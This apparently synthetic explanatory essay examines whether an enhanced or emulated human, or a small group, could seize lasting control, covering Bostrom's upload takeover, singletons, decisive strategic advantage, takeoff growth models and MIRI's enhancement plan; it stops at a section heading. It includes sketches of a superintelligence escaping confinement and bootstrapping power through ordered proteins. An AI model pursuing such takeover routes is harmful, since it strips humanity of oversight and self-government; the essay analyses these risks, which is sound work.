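# Human intelligence amplification and the risk of control by one person or a small group

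## The scenario and the terms needed to discuss it

Human intelligence amplification means raising human intelligence by technical means, such as drugs, surgery, genetic selection or editing, devices that link a brain to a computer, or software that reproduces a brain. Transhumanists, who hold that people should be free to use technology to go beyond the present limits of human biology, mostly welcome it. Some of them also fear that if the first mind with far more than human intelligence is an enhanced human, that person, or the small group behind the project, might gain lasting power over everyone else.

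Suppose a company scans the brain of one of its engineers and runs the result as software. The software has her memories and skills and thinks as she would, but it runs on fast hardware and does a week's thinking in a day. She begins to modify her own code. She tests small changes on a copy of herself, keeps those that improve her reasoning or memory, and finds that the improved version spots changes she had missed. After two weeks, the company's staff can't follow her work. After five weeks, she controls the computer systems of every government that might stop her, has designs for weapons and factories that nobody else understands, and decides who else may have the technology. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, listed a takeover of this kind among the ways humanity could permanently lose most of its potential. In one variant, the person is biologically enhanced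 instead of being run as software. In another, the engineer stays loyal to her employers, and they hold the power.

### Routes to a more intelligent human

In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) used "intelligence amplification" for computer networks and human-computer interfaces, in contrast to artificial intelligence. By that standard, amplification had already begun, since a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test of the day. Here the term also covers biological methods and emulation. A tool that everybody can buy gives nobody much advantage, so the fear concerns methods that could make a few people far more capable than everyone else.

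The two genetic methods are embryo selection and gene editing. In embryo selection, a clinic reads the DNA of several embryos from one couple's fertility treatment and predicts each embryo's intelligence by adding up the small effects of many gene variants that studies have linked to it. The parents then choose which embryo to use. Gene editing changes the DNA directly, so it can introduce variants that neither parent carries. Both methods produce a baby, who needs about twenty years to become a capable adult and cannot then redo their own brain development.

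A brain-computer interface reads signals from neurons or stimulates them, so that a brain and a computer can exchange information without using hands or eyes. Vinge thought that even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients, and that a connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second if surgeons could place the electrodes precisely enough. Restoring a lost ability is different from raising a healthy adult's abilities above everyone else's. *We have to Upgrade*, an online discussion of these routes, includes the objections that a faster connection would not speed up human thought, which is the bottleneck, and that much of the variation in human ability arises early in the brain's development.

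An emulation is software that reproduces the working of a particular person's brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. Many writers call it an "upload" or an "em". To make one, a project would need a map of the brain's cells and connections, a model of how those cells respond and change over time, and a computer large enough to run the emulation. Philosophers disagree about whether the emulation would be the same person as the original, but a discussion of power only requires that it have the person's skills and aims. Bostrom named three ways to enhance an emulation: run it faster, give it more computing resources, or streamline its architecture. Its owner could also copy it for the price of the hardware. Most accounts of a sudden takeover by a former human begin with an emulation because none of these steps requires waiting for a child to grow up.

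Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses these methods alongside two others. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a summary of part of the book, lists five routes to superintelligence: artificial intelligence, emulation, improved biological cognition, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organisations. Superintelligence here means an intellect that far exceeds human performance in almost every domain of interest.

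### From one improvement to a runaway

The engineer in the scenario gets ahead through a feedback loop in which a mind improves its own intelligence and so becomes better at improving it further. The term for this, "intelligence explosion", comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who was writing about machines. In a 1960s passage that Vinge quotes, Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still.

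The self-improvement loop works for a human being only if the enhanced mind can alter itself. An emulation could do so quickly by editing its own code. A geneticist whose talent came from embryo selection might well invent a better method of selection, but it would benefit other people's children a generation later.

Even a closed loop need not run away, because each gain may make the next one harder. Bostrom put this into a simple equation, which *Superintelligence 6*, another summary from the same reading group, reproduces:

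rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the mind smarter, and recalcitrance is the difficulty of getting a further gain from a given amount of effort. At first the effort comes from the project's staff and the outside scientists whose results they use. If effort and recalcitrance both stay constant, intelligence rises at a constant rate. Once the mind does most of the work itself, the effort grows with its intelligence. If intelligence is I, effort is kI and recalcitrance is a constant R, then intelligence rises at the rate kI/R, which is exponential growth with a doubling time of 0.69 × R/k. But if recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, so that R = cI, the rate is k/c, which is constant again. Which pattern holds depends on how quickly the easy improvements run out, and nobody has measured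 that for a human mind in software.

A takeoff is the passage from roughly human to far superhuman ability. In Bostrom's scheme, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. In this report, a fast takeoff takes days, weeks or months, which is still quicker than most governments can pass a law, and a slow one takes years or longer. Emulation is the usual example of a technology that might produce a fast takeoff. A takeoff from embryo selection would almost certainly be slow.

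Takeoff speed affects how much a lead over rivals matters. If one project starts four months before another and takeoff lasts three weeks, the first finishes before the second begins. If takeoff lasts eight years, the second project is also in takeoff for nearly all of that time, and governments have years to notice and respond.

"Far superhuman" can also mean more than one thing. Vinge distinguished a mind that thinks faster than a human, which he called weakly superhuman, from one that thinks better. A mind running a million times faster than a human brain would fit a year of thought into about 32 seconds, and Vinge expected it to find a way out of any confinement its slower keepers could devise. But he doubted that a dog's mind run at high speed would reach a single human insight, even after experiencing a thousand years of life. An emulation that gains only speed has the same judgment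 as the person it came from, but much more time to think.

### Singleton and decisive strategic advantage

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. According to *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005), the agency's powers include preventing any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and effectively controlling the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

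The definition leaves open who or what the agency is. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine and an upload that achieves world domination. A singleton could also consist of many independent people who all accept the same values or enforce the same moral code on one another. It need not interfere much in daily life, and it could contain as much variety and disagreement as a liberal democracy. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton, citing the long historical trend from bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states. Because that prediction includes democratic singletons as well as dictatorships, it lends little support to the fear that one enhanced person could take control.

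The dictator's version is alarming because it might never end. A badly run state today loses people to emigration and may lose a war to a better-run neighbour, and its citizens can look abroad for a model of reform. A singleton would face none of these pressures because there would be no other states. Bostrom added that surveillance and mind-control technologies could let a singleton suppress internal challenges permanently.

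A decisive strategic advantage is one way a person or small group could gain control. Bostrom's 2014 book defines it as a level of technology and other resources sufficient for complete world domination. Under the more precise test in Takahashi's *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023), the holder must have an effective countermeasure to every move its opponents could make. The alternative is a multipolar world, in which several powers persist and none can dominate the others.

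Takahashi's test is hard to pass. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that technology good enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that domination may require much more than the ability to destroy. Being somewhat cleverer than everyone else is not enough either. Takahashi argues that many prediction problems get harder so quickly as variables are added that extra computing power brings only logarithmic returns. For example, if predicting the behaviour of n rivals takes 2ⁿ steps, a thousandfold increase in computing power lets a mind track only ten more rivals. But Takahashi allows that an advantage gained by luck could become permanent if its holder exploits it before the others catch up.

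The American monopoly on the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949 is a common test case. KatjaGrace (2014) opened an online discussion of it in *Superintelligence 7*, where one commenter thought the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and quickly building more bombs. Another answered that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of a large part of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. Most relevant here, KatjaGrace replied that the country as a whole might have managed to dominate the world, but any small group involved in the bomb project would have found it hard to do so.

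The holder of such an advantage may choose not to use it, so the advantage does not by itself create a singleton. A singleton could also form by treaty or through the slow growth of shared institutions, without anyone ever being able to conquer the others.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

Warnings about a ruler with enhanced intelligence tend to conflate three claims: that power would be concentrated in one person or a small group, that they would have no right to it, and that they would use it badly.

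Whether power is concentrated, whether it is legitimate and whether it is used well are separate questions. An emulated doctor could seize control of the world, cure most diseases and otherwise leave people alone. This power would be concentrated and used well, but it would be illegitimate because nobody agreed to the doctor's rule and nobody could end it. A leader could win a fair election, undergo enhancement with the voters' approval, and then persecute a minority. That leader would have gained office legitimately but would be using power badly. A hundred competing emulated tycoons might treat everyone else cruelly even though none of them controls the world.

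Bostrom's 2002 scenario assumes that the power is used badly, since the upload is "egoistical" and shuts other people out if it is determined to. Sebastian Hagen, a commenter in KatjaGrace's discussion, pointed out that how much a singleton uses its power is independent of whether it has that power. The same distinction applies when the superhuman mind is a machine and humans control it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper about the effects of rapid AI progress, treats a takeover by the people who control superintelligence as a danger separate from a takeover by the AI itself.

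Whether power would be concentrated depends on how fast takeoff is, how far apart rivals are, and how much control owners and states keep over the technology. Growth models and history both provide evidence on this. Whether someone has a right to rule is a moral and political question that growth models cannot answer. The closest evidence on how an enhanced person would behave comes from studies of how ordinary people act when they gain power and whether intelligent people act any better. The following sections therefore test the three claims separately.

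### The order of AI and human enhancement in late 2026

Vinge expected amplification to be a much easier road to superhuman intelligence than pure AI, but AI systems are now far ahead of any human enhancement. In early 2025, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the best models outscored doctoral-level experts on difficult science questions. Emulation has only reached the fruit fly. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) describes a software copy of 139,255 neurons that can make a simulated body walk and groom but cannot form a memory. For humans, The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports a plan to collect data over five years for a model of the brain, though its feasibility is still in question. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* estimates that the first emulation of a human brain is a few decades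 away. A human being could therefore set off an intelligence explosion only if AI development stopped for a long time, or if AI itself built the emulation or enhancement technology. A long halt has no precedent, though Deseret News (2026) reports that 1,376 engineers and other experts at leading AI companies asked in an open letter for a slowdown until humans can be sure of controlling the models. If AI builds the technology instead, the people who control that AI will hold a great deal of power before anyone undergoes enhancement.

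## The argument that one enhanced mind could take control, and why transhumanists take it seriously

Vinge described his interface and network projects in 1993 partly because he hoped they would be clearly safer than AI. People who amplified their own minds would take part in the change instead of watching machines overtake them. By the end of his discussion he had lost that confidence and wrote that amplification for individual humans "creates a rather sinister elite".

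Vinge argued that millions of years of evolution have left people inclined to treat competition as a matter of life and death. Modern life needs much less of that, because someone who loses in business can copy the winner's methods or go to work for the winner. An amplified person would bring the old instincts into a contest that nobody else could win. A mind built from scratch need not have those instincts, so Vinge thought it might be much more benign. This was a guess, and it overlooks that such a mind might also lack human sympathy and a sense of fairness.

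Vinge worried about amplified individuals, but his list of projects also included tools that spread ability among many people, such as software to help a group work better than its members could alone, and the Internet, which he saw as a way to combine millions of human minds. He doubted that governments could hold back the dangerous tools, because every advance in automation brings such economic and military advantages that a ban only ensures somebody else gets it first. In the kindest future he could imagine, humans would become their own successors, and people who stayed unaltered would be treated well and perhaps seem to be in charge.

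### Bostrom's argument, assumption by assumption

Bostrom considered a takeover by one person rather than an elite. His 2002 paper sorts existential disasters into four groups. One group, which he called "shrieks", covers futures in which humanity develops far beyond its present form but realises only a sliver of what would have been possible and desirable. Takeover by a "transcending upload" is first in that group. He tried to order the disasters within each group by likelihood, so he evidently thought this a more probable shriek than a badly programmed superintelligence or a repressive world government, though he didn't estimate its probability.

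His account takes only two short paragraphs, but it needs six assumptions:

1. Emulation of a human brain arrives before human-level AI.
2. The emulation keeps the original person's values, along with their memories and skills.
3. A mind in software is much easier to improve than a brain, and past some point it can improve itself.
4. The runaway is so sudden that one emulation becomes superhuman while everyone else remains at a roughly human level.
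5. Vastly superior intelligence gives the emulation correspondingly great power.
6. The emulated person decides to stop anyone else from uploading.

If all six assumptions hold, the future reflects one person's preferences. That is less likely than it seems. If each assumption has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all six are true is 26%. At 50% each, it is less than 2%. Bostrom also warned, elsewhere in the same paper, that people overestimate how likely a future is when it would make a good story, and a lone genius who outwits the world is a familiar plot. But these figures give only the chance of this exact scenario, and when one assumption fails, a different danger often takes its place.

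The assumption that emulation will come before superhuman AI looks the weakest in 2026, because AI is so much further along. An emulated person who arrived after superhuman AI would have no head start over it. A small group could still take power by controlling the first superintelligence and choosing its goals, a route that Bostrom listed separately. Its members would not need to be any smarter than before, but they would need the AI to obey them, a problem that an emulated ruler would not have.

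An emulation might lose the original person's values through a faulty scan or through later improvements. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), a writer on AI risk, noted in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* that a change in the balance of neurotransmitters can be enough to trigger schizophrenia. Making a mind superhuman would involve far larger changes. Vinge worried that a mind that has grown for thousands of years may have little fellow feeling for the person it once was. If an emulation's values drifted, other people would still be under its control, but the person who volunteered for the scan would no longer rule in any sense they would recognise. Drift would also make careful selection less useful, because a project that scanned its kindest volunteer could not count on the kindness lasting.

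As a partial remedy, an operator could save a copy of an emulation and go back to it whenever the emulation's outlook changed, as Anna Salamon noted in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with the researcher Carl Shulman. But each reset also erases whatever the emulation has learned since the copy was saved, so an operator who relies heavily on resets to keep its values fixed also limits how much it can develop.

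Self-improvement may also be harder than Bostrom supposed. Salamon compared the brain to spaghetti code, which is so tangled that changing one part disrupts others. She still expected progress by trial and error. Evolution improved brains by trying variations, and a project could do the same with software, copying each success to all its computers at once. Even if that failed, the emulated person could still be sped up and copied. A thousand copies of an engineer, each running a hundred times faster than a brain, would do as much thinking in a year as 100,000 engineers. Salamon thought that a single "clan" of copies might take over by economic means or by hacking. That depends on the copies staying loyal to one another, as in what Shulman calls a superorganism, which a later section examines.

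The argument also depends on a sudden takeoff. In a slow one, rivals would have time to create their own emulations, and the first would be one power among several. Yudkowsky, writing about AI, thought a sharp jump more likely than not. He offered humans as a precedent, since they ended up with all the technology even though chimpanzees were only slightly behind in evolutionary terms. The comparison is weaker for rival projects because a company that is six months behind can read the leader's blueprints and hire its engineers, which chimpanzees could not do with humans. The next section uses growth models, including an equation of Shulman's, to examine how long a leader would stay ahead.

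A mind far more capable than everyone else's would still have to turn its ideas into power. Bostrom expected it to do this by quickly inventing new technologies or perfecting designs for nanotechnology, meaning machines built to atomic precision. Yudkowsky sketched how an AI might order custom proteins by courier and use them as crude machinery to build something better. He imagined that the orders might take about a week to arrive, which a mind running a million times faster than a human brain would experience as roughly 19,000 years.

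Yudkowsky presented this as his own speculation and thought a cleverer mind might find a faster way. The process could also take longer. The mind would spend nearly all of those 19,000 years waiting for a delivery, and it would have to order again if the proteins didn't behave as predicted. If greater intelligence does not bring matching power, the emulation could give brilliant advice, but the owner of the computer it runs on could switch it off.

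Finally, the emulated person has to shut everyone else out. Bostrom called this person "egoistical", but fear would also be a sufficient motive. The emulated person knows better than anyone what a second enhanced mind could do, and may doubt that the next volunteer will be as well-meaning. Letting others in would also give up the advantage permanently, and the person can always put it off for another day. A ruler who sincerely means to share the technology, but only once it is safe, might exclude people for as long as one who never meant to share it. If the person does let others in, the future Bostrom feared is avoided, but one individual will still have made the decision for the whole world.

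### Hibbard's version, without a sudden takeover

A person or small class could also pull ahead slowly. In a 2011 conference abstract, *The End of Rough Equality of Intelligence*, Bill Hibbard observed that people today are about equally intelligent by the standard that matters for living together. An English speaker can learn French, and nearly everyone can manage the same daily tasks. Enhancement could end this equality by letting wealth and intelligence increase each other. Richer people could buy bigger brains, and the added intelligence would earn them more money.

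Suppose one person has $10 million and another has $1 million. If both earn 5% a year, the richer one stays ten times as rich. If the richer one uses the extra money to buy a better mind and earns 10% a year while the other still earns 5%, the richer one is forty times as rich after 30 years and about a hundred times after 50. In Hibbard's loop, the rate of return would rise with wealth, so the gap would grow even faster.

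Hibbard thought the most intelligent people would come to speak languages that others could never learn, which would exclude most of the population from decisions about society. Those excluded would be in a worse position than people who can't follow an expert today. A voter who doesn't understand monetary policy can ask an economist to explain it, or could in principle study the subject, but Hibbard was describing ideas that ordinary people could not understand however patiently someone explained them.

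This version of the argument could hold even if AI arrived before emulation, no mind rewrote itself, and there was no sudden runaway growth in intelligence. Nobody would have to decide to exclude others, because the price would exclude anyone who could not afford it. Hibbard also applied the argument to machines that serve different people, so a rich person could gain the advantage without altering their own brain.

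The gradual version depends on its own assumptions. The loop weakens if each extra dollar buys less intelligence than the last, or if extra intelligence brings in less and less money. It also weakens if prices fall so quickly that most people can afford what only the rich could buy a few years earlier. The loop also produces a class of people with competing interests, who may restrain one another, rather than a single ruler. Governments would have decades to tax the winners or subsidise everyone else.

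Hibbard expected voters and politicians to support AI designs that stop a machine from taking control of all humans, but he thought politics would probably favour joining AI to people who are already wealthy and powerful. He considered the combination of superior intelligence and corruptible human nature the greatest threat from AI. His abstract contains no measurements, and he based the claim that power corrupts on a general reading of history. Later sections compare that claim with historical cases and laboratory studies.

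### Why supporters of enhancement worry most

Transhumanists generally accept that software could reproduce a human mind and that human intelligence could rise well above its present peak, which is why they welcome enhancement. Someone who rejects either possibility has no reason to fear an emulated dictator, but transhumanists cannot dismiss the risk on those grounds. They disagree instead about when such a mind might exist, how much power it would have, and what its character would be.

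Transhumanists also think there is more to lose. Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. By that definition, a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would be horrible but endurable, because humanity could recover. An emulated ruler who treated everyone mildly but never let anybody else upload could be an existential disaster, because most of what people might have become would be lost for ever. Someone who mainly wants life to go on as it is might tolerate such a ruler, but a transhumanist who looks forward to much longer lives, greater minds and settlement far beyond Earth would think nearly everything of value had been lost.

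For transhumanists, refusing the technology would not solve the problem either. Bostrom counted it as an existential disaster if humanity never developed beyond its present condition. He also noted that many people alive today would like to live long enough to be enhanced. If their survival is a large part of what makes the future desirable, delay would also do harm. He left open whether it is, but the question helps explain why supporters of enhancement who fear a takeover usually look for a safer order of events and seldom ask for a permanent ban.

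Bostrom still supported enhancement. In the same paper, he included intelligence augmentation among the technologies that could reduce a wide range of risks, and saw a strong initial case for pursuing it vigorously. He conceded in a footnote that enhancement could make evil people better at carrying out their plans, but added that people can also use hammers to crush skulls. This comparison does not answer his own upload scenario, in which only one person has the enhancement and can stop anyone else from getting it. It works for a product that anybody can buy, since the people who have it can defend themselves against each other.

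Transhumanists might be expected to dismiss this worry, and their support for the technology makes it less likely that they invented the danger as an excuse to oppose it. That does not make the worry especially reliable, though. Most of them share the same beliefs about emulation and runaway intelligence, and many read and worked with one another, so an error in those beliefs would mislead everyone who shares them.

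### From "AI first" to "humans first"

The same people had to decide whether to encourage human enhancement as an alternative to AI. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter distinguished whether enhanced humans could come before AI from whether anybody should want them to. He doubted that they could. Simulating a brain on a computer means reproducing a great deal of messy biology, which takes far more processing power than the brain itself has. He thought the ability to scan a brain neuron by neuron would most probably come from nanotechnology, which could also build a desktop computer more powerful than all human brains combined. By then, researchers would have spent years studying detailed pictures of neural circuits. To upgrade an emulation, they would also have to understand how the brain's main functions produce intelligence. Yudkowsky compared the emulation route to building a jumbo jet by inflating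 a bird. He argued that anybody with the necessary hardware and knowledge could build an AI more easily.

AI has indeed come first, although its developers needed neither nanotechnology nor a detailed map of the brain. Yudkowsky was less sure which route was safer. A kind human already has the moral complexity that designers would have to build into an AI. An AI, however, can have an architecture designed for stable self-improvement, with safety margins that the brain did not evolve. His first thought about the damage an evil enhanced human might do was that such a person might be creative enough to build their own self-improving AI. On that view, limiting superhuman intelligence to enhanced humans would not prevent self-improving AI for long.

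He also rejected the idea of leaving AI safety to future enhanced humans. Regulators might not approve the experiments, and even geniuses take years to learn their subject. If AI turned out to be easier to build, the wait could be fatal. He said he would be pleasantly surprised to be wrong, and did not claim to be very confident that AI was either the easier or the safer route.

Many of his colleagues hoped that emulation would come before AI with general human-level abilities. In an informal poll at a workshop during the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of intelligence, the vast majority of participants thought emulation would provide a safer route to such AI. In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon reported the poll and suggested three ways emulations might help. A project could use existing knowledge of human psychology to choose suitable people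 to emulate and design institutions that reward good behaviour. Many copies of fast emulations could monitor AI systems that were less like humans. And because emulated researchers could do more thinking for each unit of computing power, they could rely more on theory and less on building huge systems to see what happens.

In her talk, Salamon estimated the extra time. She said the United States built an atomic bomb four years before the next country did. If a project with a similar lead reached emulation first and ran its researchers a thousand times faster than a brain, it would have 4,000 years of thinking time to design safety measures, or 400 years if it ran them a hundred times faster.

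A team that has 4,000 years to make AI safe could also use that time to plan how to rule everyone else. The safety benefit is largest when one project is far ahead and nobody can catch it, which are also the conditions for the takeover Bostrom describes. Salamon was aware of this danger, and described emulation as an unstable stage that might lead to a controlled intelligence explosion, an uncontrolled one, totalitarianism or extinction. She thought humanity's chances were probably better with emulation than without it. She was least sure whether anyone could make emulation arrive before AI, since better brain imaging, computing hardware and neuroscience would also speed up brain-like AI.

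This last problem decided the matter at a two-day workshop after the 2011 summit. Readers discussed the workshop's report in the online thread *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*. The participants' best guess was that humanity should not speed up work on emulation, even if one hoped emulation would come first, because doing so would, if anything, bring machine superintelligence sooner and leave less time to prepare. The report put the chance of a good outcome at only about 14% if an AI designed from scratch came first. It also acknowledged that the exercise had many shortcomings, so the figure is more a reflection of one small group's mood than a measurement.

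Some readers in the thread also discussed what would happen if a single group dominated emulation. One pointed out that such a group could spend thousands of subjective years on AI safety, compared with the 50 to 80 years researchers might otherwise have, but thought it unlikely that a safety-minded group would win the race. Another argued that whoever dominated emulation would have no strong reason to rush into building AI, because AI would give them little they did not already have. Bostrom's paper treats one party's control of emulation as the disaster, whereas these readers discussed it as a possible way to avoid one, provided the right people were in control.

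Yudkowsky's advice changed as he lost hope that researchers would make AI safe in time. He co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of superhuman AI. In a strategy update, MIRI (2024) called for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It also reported that Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares thought humanity, at its present level of ability, should not try to solve alignment, the problem of giving an AI the goals its designers intend. They wanted people to pursue cognitive enhancement first, for example through uploading, and leave alignment to the smarter humans who resulted. Soares thought enhancement was far less risky than AI designed from scratch, and that regulators could judge the signs of success much more easily.

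MIRI's plan adds an enforced halt to AI development to the strategy that Yudkowsky had called unworkable in 2008. He had objected that AI would arrive while everyone was waiting for enhanced humans, and a halt would remove that objection. The plan therefore depends completely on the halt, and MIRI itself thought its policy work very unlikely to succeed, though less unlikely than any other plan it knew of. One reader of the update also questioned the need for enhancement, pointing out that perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, which is too few to show that ordinary humans can't solve it.

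MIRI's plan to enhance humans could repeat a mistake from its own history. When Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000, they wanted to build superhuman AI as fast as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky soon decided that this was completely wrong, and the organisation changed course around 2003. Unlike an AI, enhanced humans would start with human values, but they might not become kinder as they became cleverer. The 2024 update does not explain who would choose them or who could stop them.

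### Benson-Tilsen's case for and against amplification

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification and blogs as tsvibt, gives a more detailed assessment in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025). Its main subject is whether amplification would raise or lower the risk that AI destroys humanity. The argument in favour of amplification begins with a "reversal test". Making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level of intelligence were exactly the best one, so raising it would probably help. Benson-Tilsen added that good outcomes need more ideas than bad ones do, just as a surgeon needs far more knowledge than someone who only cuts a patient open. Extra intelligence should therefore favour those trying to do good.

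The reversal test is about how intelligent people are in general, not how intelligence is distributed among them. An argument for raising a million people by 30 IQ points therefore gives little support to raising one person far beyond everybody else.

In a section on empowerment, Benson-Tilsen argued that if only a small part of the population has access to a powerful technology, people who already reject society's moral rules might capture it and escape regulation. Or the people with access might begin to reject those rules because they have that access. Wide access would counter this risk because it would also make the majority better at restraining those who misuse their abilities. Benson-Tilsen stressed that this benefit depends on the technology becoming widely available.

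The companion essay, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, collects reasons to think that amplification might make matters worse. Benson-Tilsen did not believe all of them, and described the essay as a broad search for anything that might change a supporter's mind. The essay assumes open access from the start, on the grounds that restricting amplification to a few people would be largely impractical and morally fraught. Parents already use embryo screening to reduce their children's risk of disease, so society has a strong interest in making related methods available to everyone.

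With open access, there is no single ruler to consider, so the passage on concentration of power is about a large early group of enhanced people who form a close community. They might talk mainly to one another, make the same mistakes and stop noticing each other's faults. They might be overconfident, and the public might trust them too much. They might also wrongly persuade society to let them build advanced AI. Such a group could have enormous influence without taking office or breaking the law.

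Benson-Tilsen also thought that society might find enhanced people hard to regulate. Institutions have no experience with people so far outside the normal range. Officials might be unable to understand what enhanced people were doing, detect their lies or enforce punishments. Parents who adopt the technology early, while it is controversial, may be more overconfident and more willing to break rules than most, and may raise their children to serve a cause. A government that forces enhancement on people might also tell them what to work on. If the public persecuted enhanced people, some of them might become selfish or reckless.

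These points cast doubt on the hope that wide access will help the majority keep order. Benson-Tilsen expected reprogenetics (methods such as embryo selection and gene editing) to be the most practical form of strong amplification. Such methods would not enhance people who are already alive. Even if every baby born from next year were enhanced, most voters, judges and police officers would be unenhanced for several decades. During that time, the unenhanced majority would have to restrain people more capable than themselves.

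Another worry is that amplification would make people more capable without making them wiser. Benson-Tilsen compared this to a three-year-old suddenly gaining an adult's strength but not an adult's self-control. A partial reply in the first essay is that judgement and wisdom are difficult mental tasks, so they may improve with greater intelligence. A reader of the second essay doubted this, estimating that millions of people already have an IQ above 145 and that almost none of them is trying to reduce the risk from AI. If intelligence does so little for strategic sense, enhanced people might be less able to reduce that risk than Yudkowsky and Soares hope, and less able to seize and hold power than Bostrom feared, since both require strategic sense.

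The open-access assumption leaves Bostrom's scenario largely untested. Benson-Tilsen saw a strong moral reason to share an effective method but no absolute duty to release it as soon as it works, and expected equal access only after an expensive early stage of development. A delay of a few years in sharing embryo selection would give nobody much chance to seize power, because the only enhanced people would be small children. But if the method were emulation, an adult who thinks a thousand times faster than everyone else could have several thousand subjective years during the same delay to decide whether to share it.

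## Growth models: would the first project stay ahead?

The first project to emulate a human being will have rivals. Whether its head start grows or fades depends on how quickly each discovery leads to the next. Carl Shulman expressed this relationship as an equation in a 2008 blog post, *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*. The post was part of an online debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, who expected emulations to transform the economy without putting any single project in charge of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts and many of the comments.

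### Shulman's equation

Shulman's argument starts when an emulated engineer becomes cheaper than a human one. Until then, a project that wants more research has to hire people, and few people know how to improve a brain emulation. After that, it can run more copies of an engineer it has already emulated. Suppose a human engineer costs $200,000 a year and the computing for an emulation costs $20,000. With $20 million, a rival gets 100 engineers for a year, while the first project gets 1,000. The first project can also run an emulation at high speed while it learns a new subject, then copy it many times. From then on, the project has enough experts, and hardware limits its research.

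The equation has three quantities. The stock of knowledge, s, is the number of researcher-years that have gone into improving the emulations. The hardware base, h, is the amount of computing the project has. The efficiency, e, is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Knowledge grows at the rate

ds/dt = h × e(s)

The right-hand side is the size of the emulated workforce, since each researcher adds one researcher-year per year. The feedback comes from e, because the same hardware can run more researchers as they learn more. Shulman treated h as fixed in the short run.

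He thought steady doubling would be a coincidence, because efficiency would have to rise with knowledge in one very specific way. With much less hardware, improvement would slow to a crawl, and with ten times more it would explode. One reader of the post asked for somebody to explain this with equations. A simple way to do so is to let efficiency follow a power law:

e = k × s^λ

The exponent λ (lambda) is the number of times efficiency doubles when the stock of research doubles once. If λ is 1, knowledge grows exponentially and doubles every 0.69/(hk). Each doubling takes longer than the one before if λ is below 1, and less time if λ is above 1.

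In this version, extra hardware changes only the speed of growth. A project with ten times the hardware reaches any given level in a tenth of the time, but its growth still slows if it would have slowed with less hardware. Shulman's claim about hardware makes more sense when the model includes human staff. A project with 2,000 human engineers and enough hardware for 50 emulations gets nearly all its research from the humans, so doubling the efficiency of the emulations hardly matters. With enough hardware for 500,000 emulations, doubling their efficiency nearly doubles the project's research. The amount of hardware therefore determines when the feedback loop starts to contribute more than the human staff, after which the course of growth depends on λ.

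### A leader and a follower

Suppose two projects have equal, fixed hardware and the same k and λ. The leader starts with a stock of knowledge of 1 and the follower with 0.8. The natural unit of time is 1/(hk), which is how long the leader would need to double its stock at its starting pace. The table gives the leader's stock and then the follower's.

| λ | At time 0 | At time 1 | At time 1.9 | Leader's lead in time |
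|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 and 0.8 | 2.25 and 1.94 | 3.80 and 3.40 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 1 and 0.8 | 2.72 and 2.17 | 6.69 and 5.35 | 0.22 |
| 1.5 | 1 and 0.8 | 4.00 and 2.62 | 400 and 35 | 0.24 |

When λ is 0.5, the follower's share of the leader's knowledge rises from 80% at the start to 90% by time 1.9, and it keeps rising towards 100%. When λ is 1, the share stays at 80%. When λ is 1.5, each doubling takes only 71% as long as the previous one, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. The leader's stock becomes infinite at time 2, or 2/(hk) in ordinary units, when the follower's is only about 72.

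The lead in time is nearly the same in all three cases. Both projects follow the same path, so the follower is always where the leader was a little over a fifth of a unit earlier, or 2.5 to 2.8 months if the unit is one year. The value of λ changes how much progress the leader makes in that time. The leader gains a few per cent if returns are slowing, but if they are accelerating it can become eleven times as knowledgeable as its rival and then pull much further ahead.

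No real project will know an infinite amount. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) studied equations of this kind for AI and took the divergence as a sign that the model must stop applying before that point. His main reason is that every feedback loop takes time to complete, and he called this time the generation time. If it cannot fall below some minimum, progress can still accelerate for a while, but it cannot reach infinity by any particular date, however large the gain from each round.

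An emulation project would have to think of a change, make it, and watch the altered mind long enough to know it was still sane. At a thousand times human speed, observing the mind for one subjective year would take nearly nine hours, which is very short by the standards of medical research but still a delay.

Ord thought a likely pattern was acceleration, then steady exponential growth at machine speed, then a levelling-off as improvements run out. Adding a speed limit changes the outcome of the example with λ at 1.5 and a unit of one year. If knowledge can never double faster than every 25 days, the leader reaches the limit first, the follower reaches it less than three months later, and the leader then stays about 11 times ahead. If the shortest doubling time is 2.5 days, the leader ends up about 24 billion times ahead, unless the improvements run out first. The same lead can therefore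 be a commercial advantage or complete superiority, depending on a speed limit that nobody has measured for emulations.

### What leakage and extra hardware do

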